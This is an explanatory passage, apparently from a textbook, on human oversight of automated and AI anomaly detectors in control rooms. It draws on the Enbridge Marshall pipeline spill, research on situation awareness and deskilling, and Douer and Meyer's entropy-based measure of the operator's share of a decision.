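On 25 July 2010, an oil pipeline called Line 6B broke open in a wetland near Marshall, Michigan. Its operator, Enbridge, controlled the line from Edmonton, Canada, and nobody there recognised the rupture for more than 17 hours. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), reconstructs what each shift saw and said.

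Enbridge's leak-detection software compared meter readings with a hydraulic model's predictions of flow and pressure. It did not use AI, but it worked on the same principle as an anomaly detector. A "5-minute" alarm indicated the largest leaks, while "20-minute" and "2-hour" alarms indicated smaller ones. The software was known to be unreliable during column separation, when a pocket of vapour forms in the pipe, because the readings can then resemble those of a leak. A specialist analyst therefore examined the leak alarms and advised the control room on them.

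#### The first shift

The pipe ruptured at 5:58 p.m. Eastern time, in the last minute of stopping the line for a planned shutdown. Several pressure alarms appeared within seconds, and a 5-minute leak alarm followed about three minutes later. The analyst on duty told the operator that column separation had caused the leak alarm. The alarm then cleared because the oil had stopped flowing. Leak alarms on this system always cleared after a shutdown, whether or not the pipe was sound. Two operators later told investigators that they stopped worrying about the low pressure once the alarm cleared. The pressure at the Marshall pumping station stayed at zero throughout the ten-hour shutdown.

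#### The second shift

The outgoing staff did not tell the next operator about the alarms. He restarted the line at 4:04 a.m., and the leak alarms returned within about eight minutes. A second analyst also diagnosed column separation. The operator was less sure, and told a colleague at the receiving terminal that either the line had drained "or else I'm leaking". By about 5 a.m. he was pumping roughly 396,000 gallons an hour into the line, but the terminal had received only 71,062 gallons since the restart. The shift lead had him stop.

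At 6:35 a.m. another shift lead phoned the supervisor on call. The analyst joined the call and said the alarm was false because column separation made the software unreliable. The supervisor advised trying another restart. The second restart began at 7:20 and lasted about half an hour, with the same alarms and almost no pressure beyond Marshall. The terminal operator had already said he was concerned about a leak, but the analyst dismissed the concern.

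#### The third shift

The next operator reviewed the records and noticed a sharp pressure drop from the evening before. A shift lead asked a regional manager in Chicago whether someone should walk along the pipe. The manager thought not, because nobody had called to report oil, and he had no objection to the control room starting the line a third time. Residents had been reporting strong smells to the emergency services since the previous evening, but the dispatchers did not contact Enbridge. At 11:17 a.m. a gas-utility worker called to say that oil was running into a creek, and within a minute or so the control room was closing valves.

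About 843,000 gallons of crude oil escaped. The two restarts lasted an hour and a half in total and accounted for 81% of the spill. The clean-up had cost more than $767 million by the time the investigation ended, and about 320 people reported symptoms consistent with exposure to the oil.

### How the ten-minute rule failed

Enbridge had made almost the same mistake before. In 1991, staff in the Edmonton control room attributed the signs of a rupture in Minnesota to column separation and instrument error, and pumped oil into the broken pipe for more than an hour. The company responded with what staff called the ten-minute rule. An operator who could not explain abnormal pressure or flow within ten minutes had to shut down and isolate the line until someone had resolved the problem.

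At Marshall the rule failed because its original wording applied only to conditions that nobody could explain, and staff had an explanation within minutes of the first leak alarm. They attributed the alarm to column separation, which was wrong but plausible enough that they stopped treating the situation as unexplained.

The rule had a stricter companion procedure, which told operators to stop the line if they could not clear a suspected column separation in ten minutes. On the morning of the restarts, a shift lead instead used a draft procedure that Enbridge had circulated for review but not approved. Under the draft, staff were to calculate the pipe's refill time before starting the pumps, and the ten minutes began only after that time had passed. The shift lead made the calculation with the pumps already running and arrived at about 20 minutes, but the line ran for 59 minutes.

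One operator told investigators that staff had become used to exceeding the ten-minute limit, because pumping more oil is how an operator fixes a real column separation. The NTSB concluded that a culture of departing from procedure had developed. Meanwhile, managers remained confident that any leak would be small, because the limit existed.

Another procedure required an immediate shutdown when three or more signs of a leak appeared together. The sudden loss of pressure, the automatic shutdown of the Marshall station and the leak alarm all counted as signs. Staff did not consider them together, because the planned shutdown or column separation seemed to explain each one.

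### Was it automation bias?

The main error in this accident was disbelief in a correct alarm, the third row of the table at the start of this section. The software correctly reported a large leak on the first evening and again during both restarts, and acting on those reports would have prevented most of the spill. People sat in front of screens for 17 hours and believed something false, but the investigation report supports attributing only part of what happened to automation bias.

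Staff disbelieved the alarms partly because few of the operators and shift leads had ever experienced a rupture, whereas leak alarms were common during startups and shutdowns. The second analyst said that three of the five calls he handled in a typical shift were due to column separation. Training did not correct this impression. One operator said the simulator had no leak-detection alarms, so staff practised recognising leaks from pressure alone and never saw the alarm and a leak together in training. The control system also used the same sound for every alarm, however urgent.

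Even so, alarm fatigue explains less than it first appears to, because leak alarms were rare on Line 6B itself. In the year before the rupture, the control centre had attributed only three to column separation, none of them near Marshall. The ground there is also fairly flat, and column separation usually forms where a pipe changes elevation. Staff applied experience from the whole network to a stretch of pipe where it was a poor guide. The operators did not first examine the elevation profile and alarm history, which would have shown this.

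Some of the conduct does fit the definition of automation bias. When the operators relaxed because the alarm had cleared, they treated the absence of an alarm as evidence that the pipe was intact, although the screen still showed zero pressure. This kind of over-reliance leads to omission errors. The second analyst may also have trusted one part of the software while rejecting another. He called the leak alarm false because the software indicated column separation, but it did so partly because its settings did not reflect a pumping station that Enbridge had closed for an inspection.

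Like the operators, the regional manager took silence to mean that nothing was wrong. But he was relying on silence from the people living near the pipe, so his reasoning did not involve automation.

The analysts had the strongest influence on the control room. The NTSB found that staff gave more weight to the analyst's interpretation than to reliable signs such as zero pressure. The first analyst had never operated a pipeline and the second had done so for 20 years, yet both reached the same diagnosis, so inexperience does not explain it. Neither analyst was in charge. The operator had full authority to stop the line, and the analysts' own instructions left the decision to start it with him. Under the control room's procedures, however, the analyst was expected to declare an alarm valid or false, so each side could believe that the other had made the decision. A supervisor with the authority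 to refuse a restart also deferred to the analyst.

### A cure for the wrong fault

Training staff to be more sceptical of automated output makes the problem worse when they already trust it too little. Enbridge's staff already doubted the leak alarm. If the company had diagnosed over-trust and given them this training, the analyst would have had another reason to call the alarm false, and the worried operator would have found it harder to argue that the software might be right.

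A lesson in checking does not push people towards either belief or disbelief. Routinely comparing every automated verdict with independent evidence would have led the first shift to question the cleared alarm and the second to question the word "false". The zero pressure, the missing oil and the flat ground all supported the same conclusion.

The action threshold from the previous section shows that the staff did not need to believe there was a leak to justify keeping the line shut. Suppose that keeping it shut until someone had inspected it would have cost $200,000, an invented figure, and that the restarts were responsible for only half of the $767 million clean-up. Restarting would then have been the wrong choice if the probability of a leak was greater than about 0.05%, or 1 in 1,900, so an operator who was 99.9% sure of column separation should still have waited. NTSB makes the same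 point qualitatively, noting that column separation and a rupture look similar on the screen, but a rupture has far greater consequences, and Enbridge's procedures did not ensure that staff ruled out a rupture first.

Before a company buys training against automation bias, it should find out which error its operators make. Its alarm log can show how often they dismissed alerts that later proved true and how often they acted on alerts that proved false. Faults the detector never flagged will not be in that log, so the company has to look for those in maintenance and inspection records.

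## Loss of situation awareness and manual skill

Comparing an alert with independent evidence helps only if the operator can tell what the evidence means. This requires situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening in the process, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Mica Endsley, an American human-factors engineer, set out these three levels in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995). When automation takes over more of the work, operators can lose this awareness within minutes and, over years, may also lose the skill to run the process manually.

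### Three ways to lose track of one tank

The methanol tank in the simulated formaldehyde plant described earlier is an example of how each level of situation awareness can fail separately. Nitrogen flows into the tank to maintain the pressure while a pump draws methanol out. If the nitrogen stops and the pump keeps running, the pressure falls. Air can then enter and form a flammable mixture, and in the worst case the tank implodes. The backup nitrogen supply takes two minutes to start.

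Perception fails if the operator does not notice that the nitrogen flow is low, perhaps because she is looking at the reactor display. Comprehension fails if she sees the low flow but blames the automatic controller. She switches to manual and asks for more nitrogen, which does nothing because the supply has failed. Projection fails if she diagnoses the fault correctly and switches to the backup, but does not expect the pressure to keep falling while the backup starts, and so leaves the pump at full power.

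An example with invented numbers illustrates the effect of the third mistake. If the pressure starts at 1.00 bar and falls by 0.01 bar a minute, and the plant shuts down at 0.97 bar, the operator has three minutes. If she spends a minute and a half on the diagnosis and the backup then takes two minutes to start, it will be half a minute too late. Slowing the pump at the end of the diagnosis to halve the rate of pressure loss would leave her three minutes instead of one and a half, and the backup would start in time.

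To an observer, failures of perception, comprehension and projection all look like a late or ineffective response, but they need different remedies. A detector that flags low nitrogen flow helps with perception. It helps with comprehension only if it also indicates a cause, and with projection only if it also provides a forecast.

### How researchers measure awareness

Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique freezes a simulation at a moment participants cannot predict. The screens go blank, participants answer questions, and researchers check the answers against the simulator's record. For the tank, they might ask what the nitrogen flow is, why it is low and what the pressure will be in two minutes. The score does not depend on how well participants think they are doing. But the freeze interrupts the task, and the questions partly test memory, so an operator who knows which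 display to open can fail a question she could have answered in two seconds with the screens on.

Researchers using the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) question operators while the task continues and the screens remain visible. They usually time the answers, assuming that an aware operator either knows the answer or knows where to find it. But a slow answer may only mean that the operator was busy.

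Other researchers ask people to rate themselves. The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) has ten items in three groups, and its standard formula is

awareness = understanding − (demand − supply).

Demand is how unstable, variable and complex the situation was, and supply is how much attention the person had available. Ratings of 15 for understanding, 12 for demand and 16 for supply give a score of 19 (15 − 12 + 16). If the task becomes easier and demand falls to 8, the score rises to 23, even though the operator knows no more about the plant. An operator who is confident in a wrong diagnosis can also score well.

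### From controlling to watching

People who supervise automation are often slow to notice that it has failed and slow to take over. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. The usual explanation starts with how people learn about a process by controlling it. An operator who adjusts a valve by hand has to look at the pressure to know how far to turn it, and she then sees how quickly the pressure responds. After many adjustments she has a mental model, a working understanding of what causes what in the plant.

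If software adjusts the valve, or displays the setting for her to enter, she has less reason to look and gets less of this feedback. Her mental model falls out of date. She may not know, for instance, that the valve has been opening a little further every hour to hold the same pressure, which would suggest a leak. When the software hands control back to her, she has to work out the state of the plant before she can diagnose the fault.

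In the pressure example used earlier to explain automatic trips, the operator had six minutes and needed five, including two to find the cause. If passive monitoring doubles the time he takes to find the cause, he needs seven minutes. The alarm then no longer gives him enough time, even though the alarm setting, the vessel and the written procedure are unchanged.

### Bainbridge's argument

The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the wider problem in *Ironies of automation* (1983). Designers automate a plant partly because they regard operators as unreliable. But designers make mistakes too, and they can automate only the tasks they know how to specify. Operators are left with the rest, chiefly monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails.

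People are poor at both monitoring automation and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge cites vigilance research which found that even motivated people cannot stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Designers therefore add automatic alarms, but someone then has to notice when the alarms stop working. Taking over requires an up-to-date picture of the process and practised skill, which fades without use. Bainbridge observed that operators who ran plants by hand would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, but operators who take over after an automation failure have no time to do this.

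The automation also handles the ordinary problems, so those that reach the operator tend to be unusual. The operator therefore needs more skill than a manual operator but gets less practice. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

This argument applies to AI anomaly detectors because they are automatic alarms. If a detector raises no alert for a month, either the plant is healthy or the detector no longer picks up faults, and an operator who has stopped following the readings cannot tell which.

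Bainbridge based her argument on industrial experience and psychology rather than an experiment, and it does not settle whether the automation does more good than harm. Suppose a system shortens recovery by three minutes in 99 upsets and lengthens it by 30 minutes in the one upset where it fails. It saves 267 minutes overall. That is worthwhile if downtime is the only loss, but not if the plant has only 20 minutes to spare when the system fails.

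### Does more automation make failures worse?

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had participants make navigation decisions with different amounts of help from an expert system, which then failed. Those who had relied on more automation took longer to decide after the failure and had lower situation awareness. They had perceived the basic information but understood less of what it meant. Endsley and Kiris attribute this mainly to the shift from active to passive processing, since participants who had made the choices themselves kept more of their understanding.

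Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) looked for the same pattern across 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. More automation clearly improved routine performance and, less consistently, reduced workload. It also worsened situation awareness and performance after the automation failed. The harm was most likely when automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions. This implies that a detector that only reports a flow imbalance carries less of this risk than one that recommends closing the valves, although both are decision support.

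The finding may not extend to trained operators in real control rooms. Jamieson and Skraaning tested it in a nuclear-plant simulator and did not find the predicted trade-off (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, 2020). Real operators work in crews, know their plant and have many sources of information, any of which might protect them.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) replied that this experiment was not a proper test. They objected to its choice of automation, its lack of a measure of routine performance and how it assessed awareness. They also thought it might have had too few participants to detect an effect, and that the operators' own ratings partly supported the trade-off. These are fair reasons not to treat the result as a refutation, but there is still no evidence that the trade-off occurs among experienced process operators. A plant should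 therefore regard it as a plausible risk and test for it on its own simulator.

### AI advice in a simulated control room

The closest evidence on AI comes from the formaldehyde plant. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) describes a support system that uses a probabilistic model, built largely from the plant's physical equations. The model flags a fault when readings conflict, such as when nitrogen flow is low while the automatic controller is on. It compares actions by their expected cost over the next ten minutes and recommends the best, for example a nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour. A second program, trained by trial and error, narrows this range to a single figure, such as 5.6. If that figure falls outside the model's range, the operator sees only the range.

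Amazu and colleagues divided their 92 participants into four groups of 23 and analysed data from 87. The first group had a basic alarm system, the second had prioritised alarms, the third also had procedures on screen, and the fourth had all of these plus the AI. Comparing the last two groups therefore isolates the effect of the AI. The table shows the differences that were statistically significant.

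| Measure | Pressure controller fails | Nitrogen supply fails | Reactor cooling fails, with a flood of alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first action | Shorter with AI | Shorter with AI | No significant difference |
| Time to recover | Shorter with AI | Shorter with AI | Not applicable |
| Number of alarms | Fewer with AI | Fewer with AI | No significant difference |
| Accuracy of adjustment | No significant difference | Better with AI | No significant difference |
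| Share of people who failed | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The AI made people faster in the two simpler upsets but did not significantly reduce the share who failed in any of the three. In the easiest upset, almost everyone succeeded anyway, so the AI had little room to help. With 21 people in each of the two groups, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect. The AI did improve outcomes in the nitrogen-supply failure, where differences in severity matter even among people who avoid a shutdown.

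The AI made almost no measurable difference in the alarm flood, when an operator would most want help, possibly because Mietkiewicz and colleagues considered it infeasible to model the whole process and built a narrower model for this upset. Prioritising the alarms, a much simpler measure, reduced failures in the flood when Amazu and colleagues compared the first two groups (p = 0.034). However, they made 31 comparisons between those groups, and chance alone would produce about one result that strong.

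#### Awareness and workload

Mietkiewicz and colleagues compared 25 people who had the AI with 23 who did not, most of them students. During the task, participants with the AI scored significantly lower on SPAM overall and on its monitoring and intervention items, but not on its planning items. The two groups' self-ratings on SART did not differ significantly. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that people relied too heavily on the AI's advice, while those who worked through the ordinary procedures took longer but understood the situation better.

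*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) reports lower scores with the AI on both measures of situation awareness, SART and SPAM, yet its abstract and conclusion claim that awareness increased. The detailed results deserve more weight than the summary, but they are also hard to interpret. The paper gives the SART formula as demand minus supply, and on that formula a lower score would not mean lower awareness. SPAM scores rose with the number of alarms a person faced, and the AI group had fewer alarms, so its lower SPAM scores may partly reflect having less to monitor rather than understanding less.

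Eye-tracking offers some support for the out-of-the-loop explanation. Abbas and colleagues found that after a critical alarm, people with the AI looked more at its suggestions and less at the procedures. But Amazu and colleagues found no significant difference in how many process displays people with and without the AI opened. People seem to have consulted the AI instead of the procedures, but it is less clear that they stopped looking at the plant.

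The evidence on workload is weaker than the abstracts imply. Mietkiewicz and colleagues used a standard questionnaire covering six kinds of demand and found no significant difference in the total score with and without the AI. Only frustration was lower with the AI. Average heart rate was also lower, but the difference was borderline significant in one statistical test (p = 0.05) and not significant in another (p = 0.09). A safer conclusion is that the AI made the work less frustrating.

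#### What the correlations can't settle

The differences between groups are reasonable evidence of the AI's effect, because the groups otherwise had the same tools. Much of the other analysis is correlational. Abbas and colleagues report that, among people with the AI, those who followed its suggestions more closely had better situation awareness. Following the advice may have helped them understand the plant, but it is just as possible that people who understood the plant found the advice easier to follow.

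The same problem affects the models that Amazu and colleagues built to predict failure. The number of alarms was among the strongest predictors, but a wrong action also causes more alarms, so the number is partly a result of failing. Low SART scores also predicted failure, but participants gave those ratings after each scenario, when many would have known how it had gone. The two main models also give different results for the alarm flood. One predicts the best chance of success for the group with prioritised alarms and paper procedures (52%, against 31% with the AI), and the other for the group with the AI (45%, against 38%).

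Abbas and colleagues also trained a model to predict from the plant's logs when a person was about to fail, and report 95.8% accuracy in the alarm flood. They propose that the system could then offer to take over, and do so only if the operator confirms. The takeover would therefore depend on approval from someone the model has just predicted is about to fail.

The most serious gap is that none of the scenarios tested a takeover after the AI failed. Abbas and colleagues assume in the experiment that its control suggestions are ideal. The results therefore show that people may know less about the plant while good advice is available, but not how they would perform if the advice were wrong or stopped. The three papers also come from one research project and appear to use the same experiment, so their agreement is not replication. Mancuso (2025) claims more generally that lower levels of automation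 support awareness but require more mental effort. That claim rests partly on the study by Abbas and colleagues, so it is not independent confirmation either.

### Skill that fades over years

Operators can lose situation awareness and manual skill separately. A controller who returns from a ten-minute telephone call may know nothing about an upset that began during the call, though she is fully able to handle it. A good briefing restores her awareness in a few minutes, but the outgoing shift at Enbridge did not give one. Another controller may have followed every reading but not controlled a reactor's temperature manually for ten years. He needs practice, which a briefing cannot replace. The formaldehyde experiments used scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes, which are too short to show whether AI support erodes skill.

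The best-known recent evidence on that question comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible polyps. They compared colonoscopies performed without the AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

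A fall of about a fifth is large, but the study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused it. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Three months is a short time for an expert to forget how to recognise a polyp. If the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have got out of the habit of searching carefully rather than lost the ability, and a habit is probably easier to restore.

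In endoscopy, as in a control room, software takes over part of the search for something abnormal, and the person must still find it when the software is unavailable. But an endoscopist finds an adenoma in about one patient in four and so practises constantly, while a controller may go more than a year between real faults. Controllers therefore have less everyday practice to lose to AI, and may depend more on simulator training, which a company can continue whatever detector it installs. The Polish result is a good reason to check for deskilling in control rooms, but the 6-point fall can't serve as an estimate of its size.

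Aviation is a closer comparison in some respects, though the evidence is older and concerns conventional automation. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their instrument scanning and manual control skills were mostly intact, even when they rarely practised them. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigation step and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

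Diagnosing a plant upset is more like that mental work than like moving the controls. A plant that drills its operators only in opening valves by hand could therefore preserve the skill least at risk. To find out whether diagnosis is deteriorating, the plant would have to test operators on unfamiliar faults without the detector, once before installing it to get a baseline and at intervals afterwards.

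## How much of an AI-assisted decision is the human's

An operator who has lost track of the process may approve every recommendation without changing a single outcome, even though her job description says she makes the decision. Her role responsibility (the duties of her post for which she must answer) would then be much larger than her causal responsibility (the extent to which her own contribution determined what was done). An employer can define role responsibility in writing, but causal responsibility depends on what people do when alerts arrive. Douer and Meyer developed their responsibility model to measure causal responsibility.

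### Measuring the operator's share

The measure is based on entropy, which expresses how uncertain an observer is about an outcome before seeing it. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. An event that happens one time in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, because an observer who always guesses that it won't happen will usually be right. An outcome that is certain has an entropy of zero.

Suppose an observer tries to predict whether an operator will escalate each event. The observer's initial uncertainty is H(X), where X is the operator's action. The observer then learns Y, which is whether the detector flagged the event, and the average uncertainty that remains is H(X|Y). If the operator always follows the detector, no uncertainty remains. If she pays no attention to it, knowing Y doesn't help the observer at all. Douer and Meyer define the human share as the fraction of uncertainty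 that remains:

Resp = H(X|Y) / H(X) = (H(X,Y) − H(Y)) / H(X).

H(X,Y) is the entropy of the action and the classification taken together. Each entropy is the sum of −p × log₂(p) over the possible outcomes, where p is the probability of an outcome, so anyone with a log of alerts and responses can calculate the share. In this invented log, the detector flags 100 of 1,000 events:

| | Escalated | Not escalated | Total |
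|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 890 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The operator escalates one event in ten and the detector flags one in ten, so the operator's entropy H(X) and the detector's entropy H(Y) are both 0.469 bits. The probability that an event is both flagged and escalated is 0.09, that it is only flagged 0.01, that it is only escalated 0.01, and that it is neither 0.89. These probabilities give a joint entropy H(X,Y) of 0.595 bits. The human share is (H(X,Y) − H(Y)) / H(X) = (0.595 − 0.469) / 0.469, or about 27%.

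The share changes with the operator's behaviour, even if she always escalates 100 events:

| Flagged events escalated | Unflagged events escalated | Human share |
|---|---|---|
| 100 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 0% |
| 90 of 100 | 10 of 900 | 27% |
| 50 of 100 | 50 of 900 | 81% |
| 10 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 100% |

In the last row, the operator escalates a tenth of the flagged events and a tenth of the unflagged ones, so the flag does not affect her decisions.

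The operator's share is 27%, even though she departed from the detector on only 20 of 1,000 events, or 2%. Escalations are rare, so a few departures make them considerably harder to predict, which raises her share well above the percentage of decisions she changed.

Anyone who applies the formula should check which version they have, because *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) appears to misprint it, subtracting H(X) instead of H(Y) from the joint entropy. The two are equal in the log above, so both versions give the same result. But if the operator escalated 50 flagged events and no others, the correct formula would give 35% and the misprinted one 99%.

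### What the model predicts

Researchers can also predict the human's share of a decision before anyone installs a system, mainly from how well the person and the detector can each tell a fault from a normal event. They express this ability as d′ ("d-prime"), the number of standard deviations between the average reading for a fault and the average for a normal event. At a d′ of zero, a person or detector can only guess.

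Douer and Meyer assume an ideal operator who knows exactly how good the detector is, combines its output with her own evidence optimally, and judges the event on different features from those the detector uses. They first applied the model to an autonomous weapon that classifies targets, but the same mathematics applies to any two-way classification. When the detector's sensitivity (d′) is more than twice the operator's, her predicted share of the decision falls below 20%. At three times, it is close to zero. If both are equally good, her share is between 40% and 60%. If both are equally poor, it is between 60% and 80%, because a poor detector gives her little reason to change her mind.

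The model also predicts that a human in the loop and a human on the loop can have the same share. In both arrangements, the person receives the same information and can reverse the system's choice. They differ only in what happens if the person does nothing, which the model doesn't include.

### Sixty students and a stream of rectangles

Real operators are not ideal, so Douer and Meyer tested the predictions on 60 students at Tel Aviv University. The task simulated quality control in a factory. Each item appeared as a rectangle. Defective items were longer on average, but their lengths overlapped with those of good items. A red or green square showed the classification system's output. The student then accepted or rejected the item and saw at once whether the choice was correct.

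Four in ten items were defective. A correct choice earned one point, rejecting a good item lost one and accepting a defective item lost two. The experimenters controlled the students' ability by changing how much the lengths overlapped. Half the students had a d′ of 1.0 ("weak") and half had 2.3 ("strong"). Every student worked with both a weak system (d′ of 1.0), which was right 69% of the time, and a strong one (d′ of 2.3), which was right 87% of the time. Students did 100 trials with each system. To allow for learning, the experimenters told them that only the second 50 would count.

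| Human | System | Predicted human share | Measured human share | Best possible joint d′ | Joint d′ achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.6 |

As predicted, students contributed less when the system was better and more when they were better themselves. The large discrepancy, in the second row, was for weak students with a strong system. They should have left nearly everything to the system, but their measured share was almost four times the predicted one. Douer and Meyer attribute this to the students' overconfidence in their own view of the rectangle.

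These students would have scored better if they had ignored the rectangles and followed the square. Their joint d′ was 2.0, lower than the 2.3 the system achieved alone, but the loss was modest. If both kinds of error were equally likely, a d′ of 2.0 means being right about 84% of the time instead of 87%, or roughly 31 points over 50 items instead of 34. A human share that is far too high can therefore reduce accuracy only slightly, at least in a task where one kind of mistake is only twice as bad as the other.

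By contrast, the strong students and the strong system did better together than alone, with a joint d′ of 2.6 compared with 2.3 for each. The students' share of 60% was also higher than predicted. They contributed useful evidence of their own, although they did not combine it perfectly with the system's.

### When a cautious threshold raises the human share

A second experiment tested the prediction that an operator should rely less on a detector whose threshold reflects different priorities from hers, even if it is much better than she is at telling faults from normal events. Thirty new students, all weak at the task, worked with two strong systems. One used a threshold suited to the students' own scoring rules. The other was set to let almost no defects through. It caught 99.6% of defects but also flagged 65% of the good items, so only about half of its red verdicts were correct.

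| System's threshold | Predicted human share | Measured human share | Best possible joint d′ | Joint d′ achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suited to the task | 12% | 43% | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Extremely cautious | 73% | 85% | 1.4 | 1.0 |

The first row closely matches the earlier result, which makes a chance finding less likely. In the second row, the students' share doubled and their joint d′ halved to 1.0. This was no higher than the ability the experimenters had set for them without the detector, so they gained almost nothing from a very capable detector.

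Much of the loss was unavoidable once the threshold was set, because even ideal use would have achieved only 1.4. The rest came mainly from the green verdicts, which students often overruled even though they were right 99% of the time. Students responded to red verdicts almost perfectly. Overruling green verdicts is the reverse of the omission errors described earlier, in which people trust a detector too much when it raises no alarm. This may be because the students had to look at every rectangle anyway, while a controller has other work to do when no alarm sounds.

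The two experiments make it hard to treat a larger human share as a goal. A company could double its operators' share by installing a badly set detector, and an auditor who looked only at the share would record an improvement in human control. In a control room, a very cautious threshold is understandable, since a missed fault may do far more harm than a false alarm. The operators would then decide more for themselves, but mostly because the alerts gave them little information.

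#### How well the model fits

Douer and Meyer report a correlation of 0.98 between the predicted and measured shares across the six conditions, which shows that the two rise and fall together but not that they are close in size. The predicted shares run from 12% to 87% and the measured ones from 43% to 85%, so the model ranked the conditions well but greatly understated the human share where it predicted a small one. A regulator would worry most about these conditions, in which a person nominally approves the output of a much better system.

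The experiments are a poor guide to how large the human's share of a decision is in a plant. Defects were common, participants got immediate feedback on every choice, and nothing dangerous could happen. An operator who sees one real fault a year has little chance to learn how her judgement compares with the detector's. She could overestimate herself even more than the students did, or she could give up judging for herself and follow the detector.

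### A control room with a share of zero

Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, applied the measure to an Israeli cheese factory. The detector is a conventional sensor, not AI. It signals when one of 30 milk containers is empty, and the operator then presses a button that flushes the container with detergent. About once a month across all the containers, an electrical short makes a sensor report that a container is empty when it still holds milk. Flushing it ruins the milk and costs an average of 5,040 shekels. Climbing up to look inside first takes 15 minutes and, if the alert was correct, costs 750 shekels in lost production.

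Each container runs empty 4.8 times a day, so 99.975% of the alerts are true. Operators estimated that they could tell from memory whether a container was empty about 90% of the time. An operator who believes that a container still holds milk despite an alert therefore has only about a 0.2% chance of being right. Following the alert costs about 11 shekels on average in ruined milk, and checking costs about 748. The best policy is to follow every alert, which makes the operator's share of the decision zero.

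Douer and colleagues described a case to five staff at one factory in which an operator followed a false alert and ruined 10,000 shekels' worth of milk. The factory's control-room operator thought his counterpart in the case had acted mostly correctly. The shift supervisor held the counterpart fully responsible, and the chief financial officer and the quality manager largely agreed. In another case, an operator checked a suspicious alert that proved to be true, and three of the five still held him responsible for the cost of the delay. Douer and colleagues describe these answers as anecdotal, and five people in one factory can't show how common such judgements are.

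The supervisor's reasoning nevertheless exposes a weakness in the calculation. He said that the operator should have called him, because he had filled the container himself half an hour earlier. A full container lasts about four hours, so that information would have raised the probability of a false alert far above 0.2%. The calculation treats the operator's knowledge as a guess that is right 90% of the time, and it allows him only to flush or to climb the ladder. The zero is correct for those two options, but the model leaves out escalation. When the operator suspects that the container is full, a phone call would be worth making if it costs less than about 11 shekels.

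### Agreement, dissent and the rare veto

The formula can't distinguish agreement from obedience. Suppose an operator checks an independent gauge after every alert, and the gauge confirms the alert each time. She escalates exactly the events the detector flagged, so her share is zero, the same as that of a colleague who escalates every alert without checking. The measure is a defensible record of her unique contribution, since the outcomes would have been the same without her. But it can't show whether she was careful, and a company that rewarded a high share would penalise her for confirming correct alerts.

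The human's share rises when they disagree with the detector, whether or not they have a reason to. The pipeline controller in the earlier example had 20 seconds and no independent information, and she approved 80% of recommendations. Her approvals and refusals were no better than chance, but if the detector flagged 100 of 1,000 events, her share would be about 18%. If she approved every recommendation, her share would be zero. An operator who escalated events by rolling a die would have a share of 100%.

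An operator who always did the opposite of what the detector indicated would have a share of zero despite her constant dissent, because an observer who knew the detector's output could predict her every action. The share would be undefined for an operator who never escalated anything, because her H(X) would be zero and the ratio would be zero divided by zero. Such an operator would be dismissing every alarm, an extreme case of the disbelief that contributed to the Marshall spill.

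Douer and Meyer partly address the problem of random dissent with their theoretical share, which assumes an operator who makes the best use of what she knows. If she had no information of her own, she would approve all the recommendations or none of them, and so would contribute nothing. A measured share well above the theoretical one is a sign of noise or overconfidence, as it was among the weak students. But calculating the theoretical share requires an estimate of how well the operator would do alone, which few plants have.

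The average can also hide a single important decision. Suppose an operator follows the detector on 999 of 1,000 events and refuses one shutdown that would have cut off a reactor's cooling. Her share is about 1.7%. It would be the same if she had made a terrible mistake and refused the only necessary shutdown, because the formula includes actions and classifications but not consequences.

Other measures give very different results for such a veto. Douer and Meyer describe the counterfactual pivotality model, which psychologists have used to study how people assign responsibility within groups. In this model, a person's responsibility is 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before her action made the difference. The operator's veto decided the outcome by itself, so N is 0 and her responsibility for that event is 100%. If a second operator had independently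 refused the same shutdown, and either refusal was enough to prevent it, N would be 1 and each operator's responsibility would be 50%. Douer and Meyer object that the model needs a known set of actions and a known outcome, so a designer can't use it to predict an average over future events. The 1.7% and 100% figures measure different things, and an accident inquiry will usually care more about the second.

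### Changing conditions and missing time

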